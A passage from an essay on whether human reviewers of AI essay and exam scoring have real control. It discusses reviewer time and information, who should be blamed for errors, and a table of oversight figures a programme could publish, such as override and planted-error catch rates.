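Suppose a university gives a lecturer two hours to approve AI marks on 100 essays of 1,500 words each. Reading them would take ten hours, so the lecturer can approve all the marks in time only by leaving most of the essays unread. If a student later proves that a mark was wrong, the university can blame the lecturer, even though the marks would have been nearly the same without the lecturer's review.

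Reviewers also need enough information to find errors. A teacher who sees a suggested mark but not the rubric may miss an error despite working hard, and so may a supervisor who sees the overall agreement rate but not the largest disagreements. Reviewers must then have the power to act on what they find. The last expert to read the California bar exam lacked that power because the State Bar had already printed the exam.

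Blame should therefore fall on whoever could have prevented the error. A marker who ignores an obvious mistake should answer for it. If an engine underrates a whole group of students, the organisation that chose the engine and set the checks should answer, because no marker could have seen the pattern from a few essays. Someone also has to decide beforehand what happens when a check finds a wrong mark that nobody can explain. Williamson asks whether people would then have to re-mark every answer. A programme that lacks the resources to do that has less control over its scores than its rules suggest.

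### What a programme would have to publish

Outsiders can't tell from a policy whether reviewers have real control, but a few figures would help them judge:

| What to publish | What it would help to show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate, with the size and direction of the changes | Whether reviewers change scores, and whether they correct harsh ones as readily as lenient ones | A very good engine needs few overrides |
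| Catch rate and false-alarm rate on planted errors | Whether reviewers can tell wrong scores from right ones | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Time spent on each answer, and the number reviewed per day | Whether reviewers could have read the work | Slow reviewers aren't always careful |
| What reviewers saw before they judged | Whether their judgement was independent | Staff may not follow the official procedure |
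| Objections that managers overruled or received too late | Whether reviewers had any power | Reviewers may stop objecting if nobody listens |
| Scores changed after complaints or rescoring | What the earlier checks missed | Many students with wrong scores never complain |
| Time taken to find each fault, and the number of scores corrected | Whether the programme can repair the damage | Some faults never come to light |

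The override rate is the easiest of these to collect and to misread. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 scores and change 200 of them, all correctly, for an override rate of 2%. They caught 80% of the errors if 250 scores were wrong, but only 10% if 2,000 were wrong.

The programme can tell these cases apart by planting errors, and a couple of hundred would be enough. It would have to restore the correct scores before reporting any results, and publish the figures only afterwards so that reviewers didn't know what to look for.

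Texas has published detailed figures on how often its scoring engine agrees with people and which answers it sends to them. These figures describe the engine much better than the people overseeing it. Publishing the rate at which those people catch errors would not reveal how the software works, though a contractor might object that more detail would expose its methods.
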